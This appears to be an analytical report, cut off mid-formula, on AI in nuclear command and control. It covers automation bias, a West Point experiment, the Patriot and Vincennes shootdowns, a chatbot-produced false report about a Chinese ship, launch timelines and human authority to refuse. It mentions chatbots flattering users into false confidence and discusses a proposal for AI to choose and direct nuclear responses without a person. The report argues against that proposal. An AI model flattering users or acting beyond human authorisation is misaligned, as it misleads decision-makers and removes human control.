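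A single mistake does not prove automation bias or algorithm aversion. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and an officer has nothing else to go on, accepting its advice is reasonable, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The officer shows automation bias only by ignoring evidence against the advice or by not looking for evidence that was easy to find. This difference is easy to miss in hindsight. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, and if the missiles had been real, the same decision would be a famous example of algorithm aversion.

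Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An officer in a warning centre commits an error of commission by reporting a false attack because the software detected one, and an error of omission by missing a real launch because a filter raised no alert.

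Errors of omission can also make a false attack more believable. If a program flags sensors that are probably faulty, officers who get used to it may start to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a sensor is working, and stop asking whether a strange reading could be a fault. Algorithm aversion can lead to a false alarm too, if the software correctly identifies a signal as a reflection and an officer who distrusts software reports an attack anyway.

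### Why accurate tools make rare errors harder to catch

People tend to make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Kahn and colleagues take this finding from David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of experiments.

A likely reason is that checking an accurate tool is dull and rarely turns up an error. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check an AI summary against the original reports. If 1 summary in 10 is wrong, the officer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, finding one takes about 83 hours. Most people would start checking less, and a busy superior might tell them to.

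Another hypothetical example shows how this affects oversight. Out of 10,000 summaries, the worse tool gets 1,000 wrong. The officer catches 80 per cent of these errors and misses 200. The better tool gets 10 wrong, but the officer now checks so rarely that he or she catches only 1 and misses 9. The better tool is clearly safer, and it would be foolish to keep a bad one just to keep officers alert. But the officer now stops 1 error instead of 800, so a government that relies on the officer as a safeguard has a weak one. That may not matter for routine summaries, but it matters a great deal if one of the nine missed errors is a false report that an adversary is preparing to attack.

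Those nine errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A model is most likely to fail when its input is unlike its training data, and a nuclear crisis would produce many such inputs. Officers would enter the crisis with the trust they had built up in quiet months, when the tool was at its best.

Missile warning officers may learn to distrust alerts, because about 99 in 100 are false at the illustrative rates used for satellite alerts. They may also learn to trust a filter when it reports nothing, since it is then almost always right. The same officer could then dismiss a true alert on one shift and, on the next, fail to look for one that the filter had discarded. No public experiment on nuclear warning crews seems to have tested this.

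Language models may make people check machine advice even less. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people spending less and less time scrutinising a language model's results, and relying on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users gave people false confidence. A chatbot is therefore an especially poor source of a second opinion for an intelligence analyst who already suspects something.

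### The West Point experiment

Few experiments have measured these biases in people with military training. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran one with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university.

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with the same design, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. That experiment had 9,000 participants in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Automation bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more. Kahn and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

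Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five were harder, and some had one of the three features completely hidden.

In each round, participants answered first, usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice and were told that their team could not reach them.

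| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives a second set of overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining why they differ from the first. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. It made little difference to either group whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person.

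Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust was closer to the level the AI adviser warranted. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, and they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public barely did. They were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

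The figures for wrong and right advice are hard to interpret. According to the paper, they cover only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds would have had AI advice of any kind. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include nearly all rounds with AI advice, about half of which had right advice. In the paper's own statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice is 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are about twice the reported percentages, but the gap between the groups remains.

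The result for algorithm aversion looks less secure. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had right advice, the paper counts 229 of them as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of those 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and kept it. If they did as well in these rounds as in practice, only about 59 of their first answers were wrong, and the advice corrected about half of those. The same calculation for the public, who got only 52 per cent right in practice, suggests that advice corrected about a fifth of their wrong answers. These estimates are rough, but they cast doubt on the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, and the cadets may have been better at accepting right advice as well.

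The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but say their study design cannot prove it. In their statistical model, being a cadet predicted fewer errors, while knowledge and experience of AI did not. General military training, or the kind of person West Point admits, could explain this result at least as well as lessons about AI could.

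The cadets' respect for testing is sensible, but it did not help them in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. It helps only if tests predict how a system will perform in real use. Officers like these might give extra trust to a warning system that had passed every peacetime test, and they would be most exposed to its errors in a crisis unlike those tests.

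The experiment provides little direct evidence about nuclear commanders. The cadets were students taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. No lives depended on their answers, and no question involved nuclear weapons. The seven-second limit created some time pressure but no fear. The cadets all attended an American academy and took the survey three years after the public sample, which was international. The design could not measure errors of omission. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, the experiment also could not show how people treat a machine that is almost always right, which is the harder case for nuclear oversight.

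There is some evidence that automation bias varies between groups. It is unknown whether this finding applies to a general who has used a reliable tool for years, or to a president with no comparable training.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Writers often illustrate the two biases with two military accidents, though neither fits perfectly. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

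The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That trust made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a person would react too slowly. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous.

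These were errors of commission, but over-trust was only part of the cause. The battery that shot down the Tornado was missing some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the full airspace picture that other units had. They believed they were under attack and had very little time. More sceptical operators would still have had little evidence that the machine was wrong.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military one. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack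 had distorted how the crew read the data. Kahn and colleagues give a simpler account, treating the case as algorithm aversion and writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

The crew therefore disregarded correct information from Aegis, but there is little sign that they distrusted the system. They seem to have believed they were reporting what it showed. Telling them to rely more on it would not have helped much, but someone rereading the altitude aloud might have prevented the disaster.

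In both accidents, people who expected an attack accepted whatever seemed to confirm one. The confirmation came from software in the Patriot case and from other crew members on the Vincennes. This pattern may be a better guide to how commanders would act in a nuclear crisis than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines, because they would also be afraid and looking for signs of attack. But two accidents cannot establish the pattern, and historians hear much less about crews that correctly overruled or followed their software than about shootdowns.

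Organisations can also cause over-reliance by ordering it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have been following policy, and the decision that needed scrutiny was the commanders' choice of threshold. A nuclear command could make a similar decision by telling its officers to pass on every warning above a certain score.

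### The false report about a Chinese ship

The officers who ran Patriot and Aegis knew they were looking at a machine's output. But in spring 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military nearly acted on an AI error that arrived as an ordinary intelligence report.

An intelligence report that circulated across the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources familiar with the episode. According to an extract from their article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned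 operation, and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war".

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the analyst worked at US Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter's retelling, adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. That second step would explain much of why officers believed the conclusion, since they tend to assume that a report in the usual format has passed the usual checks. However, the newsletter is a weaker source than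 CNN.

No official account of the incident seems to have appeared. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately reply to questions, and the newsletter says the Pentagon and the analyst's command did not comment. The public does not know what the ship was carrying, which chatbot the analyst used or what made officials look again. The claim that the incident almost started a war is one anonymous person's judgment. Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to fighting, although the boarding party would have been armed and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

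Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who could presumably have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, but it is less convincing for the officers who planned the boarding. They could not have trusted a machine too much if they did not know one was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, as officers normally must, and a warning to be sceptical of AI would not have given them reason to doubt it.

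Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs Stanford's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain, or even question, where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. AI can also make bad work harder to spot. A careless analyst's report often looked careless, but a chatbot can present the same mistake in clear prose under the right headings.

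The case is partly reassuring. Officials had the authority and time to stop the operation, as well as evidence that did not depend on the chatbot, and they found the error once they looked into the report. But they checked late, and officials can watch a ship at sea for hours or days while someone rereads a manifest, whereas an attack warning would leave only minutes. A false report might also reach nuclear decision-makers long before any warning and contribute to their belief that an adversary is preparing to attack.

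People can also be too quick to blame AI. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that questions remain about the role of the Maven Smart System, which the US military used to speed up targeting, and that the likely cause was outdated data. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human error. The two accounts are compatible if people failed to update the data the software used. But to prevent a repeat, a commander needs to know which step failed, and that can be hard to find out when software blends many people's work into one recommendation.

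### Epistemic capture

*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration (2026)*, a speech given a week before CNN published its story, argues that the gravest risks of AI in nuclear operations may come from AI changing the information around a decision, speeding the decision up, "shaping what commanders believe to be true", and increasingly acting on people's behalf, rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. Shanahan says that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, increase the familiar risk of automation bias and introduce a more insidious one he calls "epistemic capture".

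The phrase "epistemic capture" suggests a commander whose whole view of the situation depends on AI, including the background knowledge he or she would use to judge whether an AI output makes sense. Automation bias is a mistake about a particular output, which a suspicious officer can correct by checking it. Epistemic capture can occur even when no output is false, and the officer may see no reason for suspicion.

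Suppose a language model has summarised intelligence for a commander every morning for six months. It tends to include an adversary's troop movements, which look important, and to leave out the dull details showing that most were routine exercises. Each summary is accurate, but the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack in any given hour gradually rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. Then the satellite system used in the earlier calculation raises an alert. The alert would have meant a 1 per cent chance of a real attack under the original estimate, but it means about 50 per cent under the new one. The satellites have not become more reliable, and the commander has made no error in reasoning.

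Independent sensors offer some protection against this. If a working radar that should detect the missiles finds nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 per cent. But radar cannot show whether the other side's leaders are frightened or planning to attack. To judge intent, a commander relies almost entirely on reports that other people have selected and interpreted, so AI summaries could do the most damage in these judgements, where independent evidence is also hardest to find.

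Epistemic capture is partly an old problem, because commanders have always depended on staff who decide what they see. A president who reads a daily briefing is already captured in this sense, and governments have gone to war over bad intelligence that people wrote without AI. But different human staffs make different mistakes and argue with each other. If the intelligence agencies, the military planners and the president's advisers all use the same model, they may all leave out the same details, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

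Shanahan seems right that AI is more likely to mislead a commander than to launch weapons by itself. No nuclear-armed state says it intends to let AI launch weapons, while AI-assisted text already reaches military decision-makers, as the Chinese ship incident shows. It is harder to say which danger is greater overall. A system that could launch by itself might need only one error to start a nuclear war, whereas a misinformed commander can still ask for more evidence or wait. Shanahan would be right about the harm as well as the likelihood only if distorted beliefs were common or commanders were bad at noticing them.

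Nobody has good evidence on either point. Experiments like the one at West Point cannot detect epistemic capture, because the participants could look at the aircraft for themselves. A better test would have two groups of officers follow the same invented crisis for weeks, one reading the original reports and the other reading AI summaries of them. Researchers would then compare what each group had come to believe about the adversary before either received a warning.

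## Time to decide and authority to refuse

An officer who doubts an AI output needs time to check it and the authority to stop any action that would follow from it. A missile attack would leave very little time, and in the United States only the president can decide on a nuclear response.

### The minutes in a missile attack

The middle column of the table follows the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, spent decades criticising plans to launch quickly.

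Blair gives no timeline for missiles fired from submarines near the coast, which could arrive in about 15 minutes according to the Congressional Research Service. The right-hand column is a rough best case for such an attack, assuming that the president joins the call within a minute. The fastest times for sending the order and starting the launch come from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

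| Step | Land-based attack (minutes) | Submarine attack, best case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning centres report how confident they are | 3 | 3 |
| President and advisers join a conference | Up to 5 | 1 |
| STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and options | 1 | 1 |
| President decides | Up to 7 | 1 |
| Pentagon authenticates the president and sends the order | 3 | 1 |
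| Crews check the order, set targets and unlock missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 15 |

In the land-based case, the first warheads explode 27 to 30 minutes after launch, so the schedule has at most 3 minutes to spare. At the same pace, the steps other than the president's decision would take 20 minutes in the submarine case, longer than the missiles' flight. A president willing to lose some missiles in their silos could take a few more minutes. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines to escape detection, which would leave no warning time.

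The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the president's time to decide at under 10 minutes, while Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies puts it at 2 or 3 minutes at best. Part of the difference may come from when the count starts. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. If the radar data arrive at minute 15, the president has only 2 minutes left to decide with both kinds of evidence.

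The president's seven minutes are enough for perhaps one question about an AI output. If checking an AI summary against the original reports takes five minutes, it would use most of that time. The warning centres have only about three minutes for their first report, and AI could give them more to review in that time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Petrov facing dozens of high-confidence alerts at once and having to acknowledge each one. An officer with 36 alerts to acknowledge in three minutes would have five seconds for each.

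Advisers may not use the time well either. Blair, who described the process as going to war by checklist (Blair, 2007), says that some fail to join the conference in time, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. Someone who knows the warning software is unreliable could therefore be on the line and say nothing.

### Launching under attack or waiting

The deadline exists because the United States keeps the option of launching under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads destroy them. The rest of the arsenal can be used later. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded, and bombers attack hours later.

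If the president waits until the missiles would have landed, it will be clear whether the attack was real, and a false warning will not start a war. AI outputs would still matter after a real attack, for example in working out whose submarine fired or which forces had survived, but people might have hours or days to question them.

The main risk of waiting is that the country might lose its land-based missiles or its ability to send orders to the remaining forces. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the option of prompt use. They argued that the option complicates an enemy's planning and so makes an attack less likely. They also recommended making forces and communications more likely to survive, so that a president would feel less pressure to use the option.

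William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to end launch on warning and take land-based missiles off alert. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that two countries with their missiles off alert would race to put them back on alert in a crisis. These are reasonable objections to taking missiles off alert, but a president could decide to wait before launching, which requires no change to the missiles.

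Weaver also pointed out that in a crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so losing the land-based missiles would matter less. Waiting would therefore do the least harm in a crisis, when a false warning would be most believable. For a country with these forces, the case for waiting seems strong.

### Does AI give leaders more time?

Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk if militaries used it well. They expected it to improve early warning and make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. They also asked the Pentagon to specify which uses of AI its promise of a human in the loop allows. One question was whether a person could simply pass an algorithm's launch recommendation on to the president, or would have to understand the data and form an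 independent judgment.

Better software could shorten some steps in the time budget. Suppose it brought the president into the decision at minute 4, six minutes earlier than in Blair's timeline. The radars would still detect nothing until about minute 10, when the missiles come within range, so the president would have only satellite evidence during the six added minutes. That time might help to get advisers on the line, but it might also encourage a decision before radar data could contradict the satellite data.

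Saving time after the decision would help more. If software could send the order and prepare the missiles three minutes faster, the president could wait until minute 20 to decide and have longer to consider the radar data. But the software would speed up or replace the work of some of the people who could question the order.

The largest gains in decision time would come before any launch. O'Brien (below) gives an example from 1962, when American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them at once could have given President Kennedy's advisers weeks to think about what the ship was carrying.

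The wording of an early clue affects how people use it. Depp and Scharre suggest that a program trained to recognise missiles being fuelled should report "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch", because the more precise report might lead an analyst to look for more information. A government could also use early warning to strike first, in which case AI would have made war start sooner.

STRATCOM also hopes that AI will speed up planning. According to Knight-Boyle, lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office review even the options that STRATCOM creates during a crisis. Faster planning could give them more time to review these options, but not if the president expected to choose sooner.

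Rivals can cancel out the decision time that AI saves. If AI saved four minutes but an adversary moved its missiles closer and cut their flight time from 15 minutes to 10, the president would have one minute less to decide than before. An adversary that automated its own forces might also create pressure to match its speed.

In their 2026 reassessment, Scharre and Depp reported that the Pentagon was still working on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, although nuclear uses were a low priority. They saw "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control. No one seems to have published measurements of how much time AI has saved in nuclear decision-making, or of what people did with that time. The claim that AI gives leaders more time is therefore plausible for the days before an attack but weak for the minutes after a launch.

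### The case for an automatic response

If people cannot decide fast enough, a machine could carry out a decision they made earlier. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might soon make this necessary. They cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could hit its target six minutes after launch. In their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces.

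They also considered three alternatives: forces that could absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and weapons near an adversary's borders that would give it equally little time to respond and push it towards arms control. They admitted that AI has many failures, and were less committed to automation than to the claim that existing plans ignored the problem.

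The proposal is attractive because a president could spend months on the decision, consulting lawyers and dissenting advisers, instead of a few minutes in the middle of the night. An adversary would also gain less by killing the president.

The best-known precedent is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. Depp and Scharre describe how it is thought to work. Once someone has activated it, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they find any, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

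Outsiders do not know how much choice that officer would have. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved, but they have published little that anyone could check.

Perimeter was meant to give Soviet leaders more time to decide. They could wait during an uncertain warning because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter also reportedly waits for signs of nuclear explosions and leaves the launch to a person. Lowther and McGiffin's system would lack both safeguards because it would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles.

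The illustrative error rates used earlier for satellites and radars show how much would depend on that assessment. Suppose the system responded whenever both sensors raised an alert. If their errors were independent, the system would start a war by mistake about once every 11,000 years. If the radar software repeated 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms, the system would do so about once every 114 years. A real system would probably have stricter rules, but no person would be there to notice when those rules failed.

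O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons made much less difference than Lowther and McGiffin thought. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien also doubted that an AI system could cope with misleading data or the loss of its sensors in a war. He suggested cheaper ways to gain time or ensure retaliation, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders on submarines, and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft.

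O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from nearby submarines could threaten Washington, as they have for decades. But if sensors miss those missiles, an AI system that relies on the sensors will too. The better protection is a force that can still retaliate after an attack, as Depp and Scharre also recommend.

According to Knight-Boyle, the commander of NORAD had advance authority from the 1960s until 1992 to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, another former STRATCOM commander, told her that governments gradually withdrew such permissions because the risks outweighed the benefits. It would be odd to give software that authority now.

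### Who can refuse

Sole authority means that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and can do so without anyone's agreement. The policy dates from 1948 and rests largely on tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs may advise the president but is not in the chain of command for a launch.

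Members of the armed forces must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order is punishable by up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or by death in wartime. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Kehler thinks an officer who receives a surprising order should ask for more information before refusing.

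This duty offers little protection against a wrong AI output, because an order to retaliate against a nonexistent attack can look entirely lawful. Weaver gives the example of a strike he considers proportionate, which would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. If the warning were false, the strike would save nobody, but officers who believed the warning would have no legal reason to refuse.

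What a doubtful subordinate can do depends on the job.

| Person | Possible action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning officer | Report no confidence that the attack is real | Has about three minutes |
| STRATCOM commander | Explain the doubt and recommend waiting | The president can ignore the advice |
| Officer in charge at the Pentagon command center | Ask questions, bring in advisers, refuse an unlawful order | Cannot overrule a lawful order |
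| Launch crew | Check that the order is genuine | Does not know why the president gave it |

The warning officer has the lowest rank of the first three but may have the most influence. In Blair's timeline, the warning centres can report no, medium or high confidence, and the president is told of the threat if confidence is medium or high. A warning officer who has doubts at minute 3 could stop the process before it reaches the president, while someone in a missile silo with the same doubts at minute 21 would probably change nothing.

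Two-person rules protect well against a launch without an order, but they are not meant to protect against a bad order. Each launch crew has two officers who must act together, and a squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews. Any two crews can launch all 50 missiles, so a single crew cannot launch them alone, but stopping a launch would require at least four crews to refuse. If each crew had an independent 1 in 10 chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the launch would be about 1 in 2,200.

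When the president raises the idea of a nuclear strike and no attack is under way, the command center can take time to question the president and call in others. AI could still have prompted the idea, for instance through a false intelligence report that an adversary was about to attack. Officers could most easily ask where the evidence came from in this situation.

### Three kinds of safeguard

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of safeguard that nuclear-armed states have developed. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment means that one compromised part can do only limited damage. Soundness of command means that somebody checks whether an order should be carried out, either through a second party's consent or through refusals further down the chain of command.

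American nuclear forces have strong safeguards against forged orders, including the president's identity codes and the sealed codes that crews use. But if the president orders a launch because of a false AI warning, the order will be genuine and every code will match.

Containment helps more with AI outputs. Using separate software for satellites and radars limits what one faulty model can do, just as requiring two crews limits what one crew can do.

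Soundness is weaker than integrity or containment in the American system, and Torges explains why convincingly. Leaders like integrity and containment because both protect their control over the forces, but they tend to resist checks on their own orders, and such checks usually need their consent.

Torges is mainly concerned with future military forces in which loyal autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might question or delay an order. The argument applies to nuclear command too. Software that turned the president's decision directly into a launch message could save a minute or two, but it would remove the officers who are supposed to ask questions. A government that wants the extra speed should first decide who else will have the power to refuse.

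### A second approver

Several proposals would require the consent of someone other than the president. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters wants the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggest requiring certification from the defense secretary and the attorney general, except under enemy attack. Some critics have found the subject more pressing since the war in Iran. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that the war should alert leaders to the risk posed by Trump's psychology.

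The usual objection is that a second approver weakens deterrence, because an adversary might hope that person would refuse or be unreachable. Knight-Boyle adds that officials might argue over whether an enemy attack had begun, which could delay the order or confuse the chain of command. She also considers it undemocratic to give an unelected official an effective veto over an elected president.

The deterrence objection is strong when missiles are in the air and the second person might be asleep. It is much weaker for a first strike, when there is usually time to reach one. Some deterrence might still be lost, because the United States also threatens first use to protect its allies. But an adversary would take a huge risk by relying on a defense secretary chosen by the president to refuse.

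A second approver would also add little protection against false warnings if both people relied on the same AI output. Suppose a president would accept half of all false warnings. If a second person judged each one independently and also accepted half, only a quarter would get past both. If the second person saw the same AI output and agreed with the president nine times out of ten, 45 per cent would get past both. The second person needs separate evidence, or at least a different adviser.

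A false warning could also trigger the exceptions for enemy attack, so the approval rule would stop applying when an AI error was most dangerous. A law could instead require the second approval until a nuclear explosion or two independent kinds of sensor had confirmed the attack. The president could then no longer order a launch on satellite data without a second approver, which seems a small loss for a country with missile submarines at sea.

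## Testing, design and training that make oversight possible

A commander's ability to reject a bad AI output in a crisis depends largely on what engineers, testers and trainers did years earlier. A president can get separate evidence only if someone has kept a separate sensor feed working. Officers who have seen a display fail in training are more likely to doubt it when it shows high confidence.

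### Choosing uses that people can check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop in Washington attended by 30 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. Presenters were more concerned about AI outputs that nobody can validate and that are meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. Validating an output means comparing it with something else, such as the original reports behind a summary.

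An output can fail this test because there is no time to check it or nothing to check it against. Five example uses show the difference.

| Use of AI | Time to check | What people can check it against | Can they validate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting that an antenna part will fail | Days | The part itself | Yes |
| Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime | Weeks | Maps, fuel limits, simulated flights | Yes |
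| Summarising intelligence reports | Hours, or minutes in a crisis | The original reports | Only while there is time |
| Forecasting an adversary's next move | Days | Nothing, until the adversary acts | No |
| Fusing sensor data into an attack warning | About three minutes | Separate sensor results, if they exist | Barely |

The summarising tool becomes harder to check in a crisis even though its software stays the same. Staff also gradually start using tools for new jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which draws on a later meeting of more than 60 people, proposes "firebreaks" to prevent this, under which a support tool could take on a more sensitive function only after a new review, tests and authorisation. But nobody will stop for a review during a crisis, so testers should assume from the start that staff will use a peacetime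 tool in one, or commanders should decide in advance when staff must stop using it.

Participants in the 2025 workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where rule-based software merges the data. This fits poorly with their own distinction between low and high stakes, because although an officer can find out which rule triggered an alert, the officer has just as little time and a mistake could do just as much harm.

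They also recommended asking whether a change in doctrine or organisation, or a simpler technology, would bring the same benefit as AI at lower risk. This is good advice, but governments could easily skip this step if they start with the technology and then look for uses for it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) offers five principles for governments. Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command, and a human "in the loop" is not enough if that person knows only what the AI has supplied. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, since a country without missiles in silos would have less reason to launch on a false warning. International limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely because states could not verify them. States can still reduce the risks from their own AI. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by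 flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons may have become unreliable, so that a person can investigate.

To help states reduce their own risks, Lin gives six signs that a use is safer:

- mistakes would cost little;
- civilian firms are pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear truth to compare it with;
- the rest of the system works without the AI;
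- a separate mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Lin says that these signs have no common scale, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it has. Counting them can mislead. A program that recognises missile plumes might have three of the signs, because companies sell image recognition, a missile either arrives or does not, and officers could switch the program off. But the stakes would still be high, and officers would have almost no time to review the program's output. For command oversight, time to review and a way to limit the damage seem more like requirements than signs to be counted.

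### What testing can prove about rare failures

A clean test record is weaker evidence about rare failures than it looks. Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

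*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

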